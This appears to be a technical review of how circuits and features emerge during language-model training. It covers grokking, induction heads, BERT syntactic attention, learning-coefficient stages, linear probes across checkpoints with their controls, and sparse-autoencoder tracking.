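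Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update, drives the cleanup by favouring the Fourier circuit, which solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, the delay between fitting and generalising disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after some time. Memorisation therefore explains why the test loss fell so late, but it can't be the only source of sharp drops.

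The restricted loss also pools five frequencies, so its smooth fall doesn't show that each frequency grew smoothly or that they grew together. In Kunin's analysis, for instance, networks with squaring neurons acquire frequencies one after another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks from training to the finished solution and describes grokking in three stages, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the solution doesn't need.

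Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because they depend on the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues said they had no way to predict when the jump would come. The measures are also hard to carry over to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that even other modular operations need different measures. The sparsity of the frequencies tracked progress well for addition, while a measure of bias towards sines or cosines worked better for multiplication.

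### Induction heads

Language models have a more widespread circuit that forms quickly. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position so far, and copies information from the positions whose keys match best. An induction head uses this matching and copying to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a text contains "The Dursleys", split into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", and later reaches "The Durs" again, an induction head predicts "leys" as the next token.

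1. At the first "leys", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "urs", and copies information about it into the residual stream at "leys".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query that matches positions preceded by "urs".
3. The key at the first "leys" contains the copied information, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies "leys" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

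The circuit works on random tokens too, because it doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where it fell more steeply. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with these changes.

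Predictions for single tokens changed as the mechanism implies. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The team also changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. A one-layer model has no earlier head to copy the previous token, so they let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

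$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the original key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned fraction between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without neuron layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

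The evidence for large models was only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints for some of them. They also suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later narrowed the claim. They found that different heads, called function vector heads, perform the kind of in-context learning in which a model infers a task from a few examples.

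### Smooth parts of a sudden circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, asked which parts of the circuit cause the sudden change. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing two labelled images and a third image to classify, from the same class as one of the first two. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to match the third image to an earlier one and copy its label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time while the model divided its prediction between the two labels present, then jumped to 99.99%.

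The team then retrained the model with some computations clamped, meaning held at their intended outcome from the start of training. The model had to learn the rest as usual.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped run |
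| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth, exponential decline |
| Copying the label | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact to produce the jump: carrying the previous token forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. They showed in a simple mathematical model that learning all three vectors in a product together makes the loss plateau and then drop, whereas learning one vector with the other two fixed does not. The cause is the same as in the growth law for deep linear networks, where each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight.

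The experiments don't show that any of the three has to form first. Which one delays the circuit depends on the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more image classes, but copying did not. Adding more labels slowed copying, which surprised researchers who had assumed that copying was easy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduced a related circuit to two numbers, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching, and found that the loss had two flat regions separated by a steep drop.

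The study also shows that deleting components to test when a mechanism formed can give a misleading date. Several induction heads formed, and deleting any one except the strongest hardly changed accuracy. Deleting the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the others could replace it. Deleting one head at a time could therefore miss a mechanism that the model was already using.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

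The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens turned out to depend on how a model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with many combinations of batch size and context length, and added six Pythia models. They scored each head by how much attention it paid to the token that induction would predict, and dated the onset to the point where the best head's score began its steep rise. For $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of updates before the onset was close to

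$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Doubling the batch size therefore means the onset comes after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. When fitted to four fifths of the models and tested on the rest, the formula usually explained 80–90% of the variation.

For Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula gives an onset near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. That step is well within warmup. It falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so nobody can observe the onset exactly. The estimate isn't an independent prediction, because the fit included the Pythia models.

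When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with repeated pairs of tokens, induction-head scores rose more steeply, but the onset didn't move significantly. With too little repetition, no induction heads formed. In data they generated from word-pair statistics, whether the heads formed depended on how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. By their fitted formula, if 10% of positions held a token that had already appeared, it had to have the same next token about 37% of the time for heads to form. If only 1% of positions did, the requirement rose to about 89%.

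### Syntactic attention in BERT

Attention to grammar can also arise suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The team measured this specialisation by how often the best heads linked words that a grammatical analysis also links.

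The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score spiked at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, began to rise sharply only afterwards. The order was the same in all three runs.

To test whether the attention pattern caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. When they applied this penalty throughout training, neither rise clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy after 100,000 steps was 67% rather than 74%. Rewarding such attention throughout left BLiMP accuracy at 74% but increased the loss on hidden words from 1.77 to 2.39. The pattern therefore seems necessary for the usual grammatical improvement, but encouraging more of it did not improve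 the model. However, the penalty makes it harder for the model to use neighbouring words at all, so some of the damage may be unrelated to specialised heads.

The results also depended on when the penalty was removed. Under the penalty, the model started to learn a different strategy at around step 6,000. Removing the penalty at step 3,000 gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, but the difference was not significant in longer runs. When the team removed it much later, the attention spike never appeared. Removing it in the middle of the switch to the other strategy produced the worst models. A model with the same architecture and training data can therefore miss a transition permanently because of what it learned earlier.

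### Stages in the local learning coefficient

The studies so far began with a known mechanism. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead looked for stages using the local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that helped explain transitions between polygons in the toy model of superposition. The coefficient describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution. For a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the range of weights with loss below a small value $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, it is 1/4.

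Nobody can compute this coefficient exactly for a transformer, so the team estimated it by moving the weights randomly near each checkpoint and recording how much the loss increased. A small increase means many changes to the weights are harmless, so the coefficient is low. They then divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing.

For a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages. Four of them coincided with changes that the team could identify, in this order:

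- The model learned which token usually follows another.
- It learned common longer sequences, and information about token positions became useful.
- Heads that attend to the previous token formed.
- Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.

In this model, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, although Singh's experiments don't show that this order is necessary. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for pauses between such stages: the gradient nearly vanishes at solutions that use only shorter sequences.

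The stages recurred with other random seeds, but their boundaries depend on how the team smoothed the curve and on its choice to look for flat points on a logarithmic time axis. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has not reached. It is a single number for the whole network, so researchers can use it to detect a change but not to identify which features changed. Hoogland and colleagues expected the changes within each stage to be more gradual in larger models.

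### Transitions that the average loss hides

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) looks for jumps that don't show up in a smooth loss curve. Its method, POLCA, splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space. It then groups tokens whose loss changed in similar ways along one of these directions.

Several groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. In one, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause, and the contribution from one weight direction dropped suddenly. Two other groups consisted of appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and similar-looking phrases such as list items. Their contributions moved in opposite directions, so a change that helped with one construction hurt the other, though it generally helped more than it hurt.

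The total loss for these groups stayed smooth. When the researchers grouped tokens by total loss instead, they found no breakthroughs except very early in training. This is the opposite of the grokking result, where the total changed suddenly and the part of interest grew gradually. If contributions from other weight directions offset a hidden breakthrough, the model's predictions for that construction may still improve gradually.

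### Memorising facts before separating truth from falsehood

The direction that separates true statements from false ones is a clearer case of linear separability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reproduces it in a one-layer transformer trained on factual statements. In the training data, true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so knowing whether one statement is true helps to predict the next.

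Suppose half of all texts contain only true statements, and in the other half each statement ends with a random choice from 100 possible answers. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the text has been truthful should give the correct answer a probability of 50.5%, for an average loss of about 2.97. If it also distinguishes the two kinds of text, it can give the correct answer a probability of 100% in the truthful half and each answer 1% in the other, which reduces the average loss to 2.30.

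In the small transformer, linear separation came long after memorisation and lowered the loss further. This order makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't distinguish it from a false version. Tests on pretrained language models also supported a link between truthful context and later predictions, but the two-phase order comes from the small transformer, so the tests don't show when truth directions form in a large model.

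### Metrics that create or hide a jump

Accuracy can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model's score for the right token rises steadily from 3 points below the only alternative to 3 points above it. The probability of the right token rises smoothly from 5% to 95% and the loss falls smoothly from 3.05 to 0.05, but accuracy on that example switches from 0 to 1 at the midpoint. Average accuracy therefore jumps if most examples reach the midpoint together, and rises gradually if they reach it at different times.

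In a model with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose slightly later than the induction-head score and the average rank of the right token. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the right token can climb from 50,257th place to second without changing it. Still, all of these measures changed abruptly at around the same time, so the choice of metric affected when the change appeared more than how abrupt it was. Chen's team likewise found that the transitions in BERT remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they plotted training by the size of the weights instead of by steps. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) had argued that many sudden gains in language models result from metrics with thresholds, but that explanation doesn't fit these cases.

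The date of an onset also depends on how it is defined. Chen and colleagues chose the sharpest bend in a curve, calculated over a fixed interval, while Aoyama's team fitted three straight lines and chose the point where the first two met. The methods should give similar dates for a steep rise, but could differ by a large part of training for a slow one. Both will give a date even when the curve has no real break.

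### From one circuit to thousands of features

Researchers noticed induction heads partly because their formation is visible in the average loss curve. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that most abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, would have effects too small to see on that curve. The same is probably true of a plural-noun feature. The well-studied transitions are therefore a biased sample, chosen because they have large effects or occur in a task with a single solution.

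The clamping experiments suggest more generally that a feature should form suddenly if it is useful only once several other parts work, and gradually if those parts are already in place. A feature that depends mainly on the current token might therefore form gradually, while one that needs two layers to work together might form suddenly. In a language model, though, nobody can hold thousands of other features at their final values while one forms. Features supply each other's inputs, so a change in one can speed up or delay many others. If Olsson's alternative explanation is right and models learn to combine heads across layers at the induction bump, many features that need such combinations could start forming at about the same time.

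## Linear probes at successive checkpoints

Researchers can use a linear probe to track one property through training, even while thousands of other features are changing, because they choose the property in advance and label examples of it. The results can easily mislead them about when the network learned the property, because a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

### How a probe dates a property

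To date the plural-noun feature, researchers collect some sentences, label a noun in each as singular or plural, and run the sentences through a checkpoint whose weights stay fixed. At a chosen layer each noun gives an activation vector $x$. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the noun is plural as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest, which gives one point on a curve. They then fit a new probe to the next checkpoint.

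The curve shows the first saved checkpoint at which a linear boundary separates the two groups with accuracy above a chosen threshold. It doesn't show whether the boundary stays in the same place, because a new $w$ is fitted at each checkpoint. Which checkpoint first meets the threshold also depends on the layer, the threshold itself and the number of labeled examples.

The number of labels can have a large effect on a probe's error. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tested probes that separate true statements from false ones, measuring error as the fraction of random true-false pairs that a probe ranks in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error was 0.151 on a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B from the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 on the finished model. With 1,000 labels, the error on the finished model was 0.21. Someone who used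 a million labels on the earlier checkpoint and 1,000 on the finished model would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

A probe with enough dimensions can separate almost anything. Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) reviews, gives the number of ways to divide $N$ points into two groups that a linear classifier with $P$ free parameters can separate:

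$$C(N, P) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{P-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

The points must be in general position, meaning they have no special alignments, such as three on one line. A boundary in a plane has three parameters (two weights and an offset). It can separate all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six.

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that a boundary can produce. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point's label is fixed. As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains, requiring the boundary to pass through a point uses up one free parameter, so

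$$C(N+1, P) = C(N, P) + C(N, P-1)$$

BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have 768 dimensions, so a linear probe on one layer has 769 free parameters. It can separate every labelling of up to 769 points and half of all labellings of 1,538 points. The separable share drops from more than 99.9% at 1,400 points to less than 0.01% at 1,700. Because a probe can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly whatever their labels, accuracy has to be measured on examples that were not used to fit it.

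Even testing a probe on held-out sentences may not show whether the network has learned a feature. At step 0, the embedding gives every token its own random vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers. Suppose researchers train a probe to identify plurals from the untrained embeddings of 600 nouns, each of which occurs in several sentences. A linear probe can separate 600 random vectors in 768 dimensions however they are labelled, so it can memorise which nouns are plural. It then scores 100% on test sentences that contain the same nouns, but about 50% on new nouns, whose random vectors are unrelated to whether they are singular or plural.

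### Four controls

Researchers use four comparisons to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from training:

- They fit the same probe at step 0, to measure what a random network already preserves.
- They shuffle the labels, to check that the probe and the test procedure don't produce accuracy by themselves.
- They fit a classifier to surface features alone, such as which words a sentence contains.
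- They hold out whole words, so that no test word appears in the training data.

The step-0 and shuffled-label controls can give quite different baselines. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of one sentence in a list of nine and trained a probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. In OLMo 3 32B at step 0, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. With shuffled labels it was right 11.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the procedure was sound. The network carried a trace of the alteration forward to the last token even with random weights, which makes the step-0 score the right baseline for judging what training added. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time.

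A probe's training and test sets have to be separated by word pieces as well as whole words. If a tokenizer splits "hedgehogs" into "hedgehog" and "s", a probe on the final piece could detect the "s" in words held out of training, even in a random network.

### Moral words, sentiment and syntax in OLMo

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed four properties at 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, roughly the same as in Pythia. The probes compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, using the average activation over all tokens. The onset was the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. The only input to a separate classifier was which words each sentence contained.

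| Property | Example of a contrast | Accuracy from words alone | Onset step | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to "protect" / to "humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | correct / scrambled word order | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

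The onsets follow the order of the third column exactly. The easier a property is to predict from the words alone, the earlier it becomes decodable, so the table can't show that models learn morality before grammar. The contextual moral onset is also imprecise, because it was at step 4,000 in two of four random splits of the data and at step 7,000 in the other two.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the model had learned something beyond vocabulary. The contextual moral pairs came in four types. In one, a judge frees either an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. On the finished model, the probe scored 84.8%, while the classifier given only the words scored 59.8%. As the model trained, the probe's transfer accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67%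 at step 2,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. The paper also describes a split by individual words, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run it.

The paper describes the arrival of moral vocabulary and sentiment as step-like and that of the other two properties as gradual, but the contrast is weak. Accuracy on moral vocabulary rose over several checkpoints, from about 59% at step 0 to between 73% and 76% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. After that it had little room to rise, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the contrast did hold, it would be the reverse of what the clamping experiments on induction heads suggest, where the jump came from the parts that had to work together.

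Probe accuracy can't show further improvement once it levels off, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to make the probe fail. This amount fell by about three quarters between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but it was nearly constant when each layer's activations were rescaled to a standard size. Most of the drop therefore came from the size of the activations rather than from how well the groups were separated.

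### Truth takes longer

Wu and Wei's data are harder to solve from words alone. A true statement such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" has a false twin that names the Marine Corps instead, and the false answer is true of someone else. They had up to a million labelled examples, and tested every probe on 36,000 more. The error fell throughout pretraining:

| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
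|---|---|---|
| Early (step 10,000 for 7B, step 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

This development is much slower than the one for moral vocabulary. A likely reason is that a model keeps learning facts throughout pretraining, and truth becomes decodable only for facts it has learned. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* also found no abrupt change in Pythia 6.9B like the one in its small transformer. Each fact could still become decodable suddenly, because the average error would fall gradually if this happened at different times for different facts.

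### The order of acquisition in RoBERTa and BERT

The idea that language models learn grammar first and facts later comes largely from studies of an older kind of model that fills in missing words. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained one such model, RoBERTa, for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints.

Their classifiers for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and phrase boundaries, made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It showed little reasoning ability. It did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects, and its score for choosing between words such as "always" and "never" was highest before training began.

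Liu and colleagues used linear probes, in the sense used here, only for linguistic knowledge. For facts, commonsense and reasoning, they had the model fill in a blank or compared the scores it gave to whole sentences. Linguistic knowledge might therefore have seemed to appear early because decoding a property is easier than getting the model to use it. However, they also tested grammar with the model's sentence scores, and results on many of those tests improved just as fast. Grammar still came before facts in those tests, and also when they varied the training text.

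Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, looked more closely at the beginning of training. They used BERT models trained from five random seeds for 2 million steps. The earliest public checkpoint after initialisation, at step 20,000, already scored nearly as high as the final one on many tasks, so they retrained the models and saved 29 checkpoints up to that step. Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and topics reached 90% of their final values in that period, while those for grammatical dependencies and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) levelled off around step 100,000. Scores for recognising names kept improving after that.

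They also replaced accuracy with codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe:

$$L = \text{bits for the labels, given the probe} + \text{bits for the probe itself}$$

A probe that memorises hundreds of unrelated vectors needs many more bits for its weights than one that exploits a single consistent direction, even if the memorising probe is perfectly accurate. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues divided each codelength by the one for the untrained network, so their measure includes the step-0 control.

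### Relations and the frequency of their terms

Some facts become linearly represented much earlier in training than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the timing depends strongly on how often a fact's terms occur together in the pretraining data. They studied about two dozen relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, at eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

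Consider the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the final hidden state that leads to the prediction "trumpet". The team approximated everything the model does in between by

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

They calculated $W$ and $b$ from the model's own derivatives, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and rescaled $W$ for each relation. To test the result, they used it to edit the activation for Miles Davis to try to make the model predict "guitar". Causality is the share of such edits that worked. It is a stricter measure than probe accuracy because it requires the model's output to change.

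Across relations and checkpoints, causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a subject and its object had occurred in the same training sequence, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object. Causality was reliably above 0.9 once the average passed roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo 7B and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model examined only in its finished version, the threshold was about 2,000.

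The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint already had high causality. If co-occurrences are spread evenly through training, a relation that averages 10,000 co-occurrences over 2 trillion tokens should pass 1,000 at 200 billion tokens. One that averages 100,000 should pass 1,000 at 20 billion tokens, before the study's first checkpoint.

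The growth law for deep linear networks offers a possible explanation. In that theory, the product of a mode's strength and the time it takes to become half learned is nearly constant, at about 4.1 for a mode of strength 4 and 3.5 for one of strength 1. If a relation's strength is proportional to how often its terms co-occur, frequent and rare relations should need similar numbers of co-occurrences. Merullo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the difference between the two OLMo models.

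A linear representation is nearly certain to form at the thresholds, but some relations form one with fewer co-occurrences. The study is also correlational, since the team did not change the training data. A model does not always need a linear map to answer correctly. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy when the prompt included examples, but causality was only 44%, and the terms had co-occurred about 21 times on average. For the relation between foods and countries, causality at one point reached 65% while accuracy was 42%, so a linear map sometimes forms before the model can answer reliably.

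### Early structure in the vocabulary

Researchers can also look for early structure without training a classifier, which avoids the problem of memorisation. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) measured the distances between word embeddings at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They correlated these distances with human ratings of word similarity and with grammatical classes.

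In Pythia, the correlation with one set of similarity ratings came close to its final value within 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. Correlations with grammatical classes peaked at around 15% of training and then fell slightly. The control sorted words into random classes of the same sizes. A random network has a distinct vector for every word but doesn't put similar words closer together, so this structure must come from training.

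The embeddings kept moving long after these correlations had settled. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the largest changes were in rare technical nouns, which moved closer to their plurals. Common words settled first, partly because an input embedding receives a gradient only when its token appears in the batch. Of the 1,000 most frequent words, only the 100 most frequent lost all correlation with their random starting positions.

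The checkpoint at which the plural feature becomes linearly separable may depend on which nouns researchers test. A probe trained on common nouns could succeed while the embeddings of rare nouns still depend heavily on their initial values.

### Carrying a probe to another checkpoint

Researchers can test whether a direction is stable by training a probe at one checkpoint and applying it unchanged at another. Suppose that at checkpoint A the activations of plural nouns average $(2, 0)$ and those of singular nouns $(-2, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. At checkpoint B the averages are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, with the same standard deviation. A new probe trained at each checkpoint is right 97.7% of the time, so the accuracy curve is flat. But the probe from A has the weights $(1, 0)$, and at B both groups average zero along that direction, so its accuracy there is no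 better than chance. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions is 0.

With smaller rotations, the transferred probe loses accuracy slowly at first:

| Angle between the directions | Accuracy of a new probe | Accuracy of the probe from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| 60° | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 80° | 97.7% | 63.6% |
| 90° | 97.7% | 50% |

Real activations don't follow this table exactly, because their spread is uneven. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees after further training. With an even spread, an old probe should have kept 82–86% of the separation between the two classes, but it kept 88–98%.

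The angle between two probes can also be misleading, because probe weights aren't feature directions. In the earlier example with "keys", "cats" and "cat", the best plural detector pointed 11.5 degrees away from the plural direction. If the animal direction later became perpendicular to the plural direction, the detector would turn 11.5 degrees even if the plural direction hadn't moved.

A shared rotation of the whole activation space causes a larger problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested this in the middle of a Pythia 70M model by taking a reconstruction fitted to the activations at step 3,000 and applying it at step 143,000. The reconstruction explained 91% of the variance at step 3,000, but when applied unchanged at step 143,000 it did worse than predicting the average. After correction for a single rotation, it explained 73%. A probe may therefore fail to transfer between checkpoints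 only because the whole space rotated. Aligning the two spaces first would distinguish this from a change in the feature itself.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treated each probe as the small subspace that carries information about its task, and measured the angles between these subspaces. Probes from different checkpoints of the same BERT run could differ by around 60 degrees, while probes from models with different seeds differed by more than 80. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the probes within one run were still partly aligned. But the subspaces had changed considerably, even though accuracy barely changed over much of the run.

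### Learned feature or preserved word

When the current word determines a property, a probe's success early in training is weak evidence that the network has learned a feature, because a probe can succeed on the raw input alone. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found that linear probes applied directly to the pixels of one set of synthetic pictures explained 99.5% of the variance in the properties of interest. Testing probes on a different style of picture was more informative. When a probe was fitted to a trained network's responses to one style and applied to another, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 or 0.53 with the true values, depending on the direction of transfer. For networks with random weights, the correlations were below 0.1.

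Moral vocabulary becomes separable in a language model at step 1,000, but this could mostly reflect which words the sentences contain. By step 4,000, the probe was 94% accurate, compared with 86% from the words alone, and it was transferring better between types of moral sentence. Together with the structure that Papadimitriou and Prince found in embeddings, these results make it likely that models learn general properties of words within the first several thousand steps. They don't establish when any one property, such as plurality, first has a direction that works for unfamiliar words.

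This objection applies less to probes for truth. In fully trained Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei's probes performed close to chance at the first layer and best about two thirds to four fifths of the way through the layers. If the words alone were enough to predict the answer, the first-layer probes should have done much better.

### Properties that probes miss

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe decodes. When Rubin's probe reached 98.3%, for example, the model's answers were still no better than guessing. A classifier trained on labelled examples could decode the location, but the model had not yet connected it to the output.

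Probes also find only the properties that someone has labelled. Researchers who test for grammatical number, sentiment and truth will get three curves, however many other features form in the same period. They can't use those curves to estimate how many features a model has at step 1,000, or whether the labelled ones are typical. And if a "plural" probe combines several narrower features that formed thousands of steps apart, its smooth curve won't show when each one formed.

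## Sparse autoencoders carried from one checkpoint to the next

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so researchers can use it to look for features they haven't thought of. Those features are hard to follow through training when each checkpoint has its own SAE. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that the numbering of the units is then arbitrary. Unit 500 might respond to plural nouns at one checkpoint and to French at another, even if the model has hardly changed.

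### How SAE-Track keeps a feature's number

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, initializes each checkpoint's SAE with the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, then trains it briefly on the new activations. If the model has changed only a little, a given unit, such as unit 500, should need only a small adjustment, and it keeps its number.

Their main experiment used the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia 410M. They trained an SAE at every checkpoint up to step 23,000 and at every fifth one after that, 57 in total. The first SAE, at step 0, was trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The series took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion for training all 57 from scratch. The team repeated the analysis at four deeper layers, in Pythia 160M and 1.4B, and in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million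 parameters.

The method relies on activations changing slowly, and Xu and colleagues give a short argument that they do. Suppose the gradient's length never exceeds $G$, and changing the weights by a distance $\delta$ never moves an activation by more than $C\delta$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, so

$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \le \eta\, C\, G$$

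A small enough learning rate therefore keeps the activations at consecutive steps as close together as required.

But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Even if each step turned an activation by at most 0.001 radians, 1,000 steps could turn it by one radian, or about 57 degrees. Xu and colleagues also assume plain gradient descent rather than Adam. They present the argument as motivation for the method, and they list widely spaced checkpoints among the reasons strict tracking is impractical. Stanford's GPT-2 runs saved checkpoints more often, every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000.

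Checkpoints with similar activations can still yield different dictionaries, because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well. SAEs that start from different random weights learn partly different features. Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE tends to keep the new dictionary close to the old one, so some of the continuity between checkpoints comes from the method.

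### Maintaining, shifting and grouping

Xu and colleagues sort features into two kinds. A token-level feature is active mainly on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on tokens with related meanings. For example, "authentication" and "getRole()" might both activate a feature for user authentication. At step 0 they found token-level features and noise. Concept-level features appeared during training, while the noise gradually disappeared.

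They read the strongest examples for individual units at step 0, at a point between steps 5,000 and 11,000, and at the end of training. The units followed three patterns:

- **Maintaining.** One unit responded to "information" throughout.
- **Shifting.** A unit that began with words starting "Catal", such as "Catalonia" and "Catalogs", later responded to "Catalan" and "Louisiana", and ended on Spanish first names. Another went from "ignorance" to "Function".
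- **Grouping.** A unit whose early examples had nothing obvious in common ended on "compelling" and "credible".

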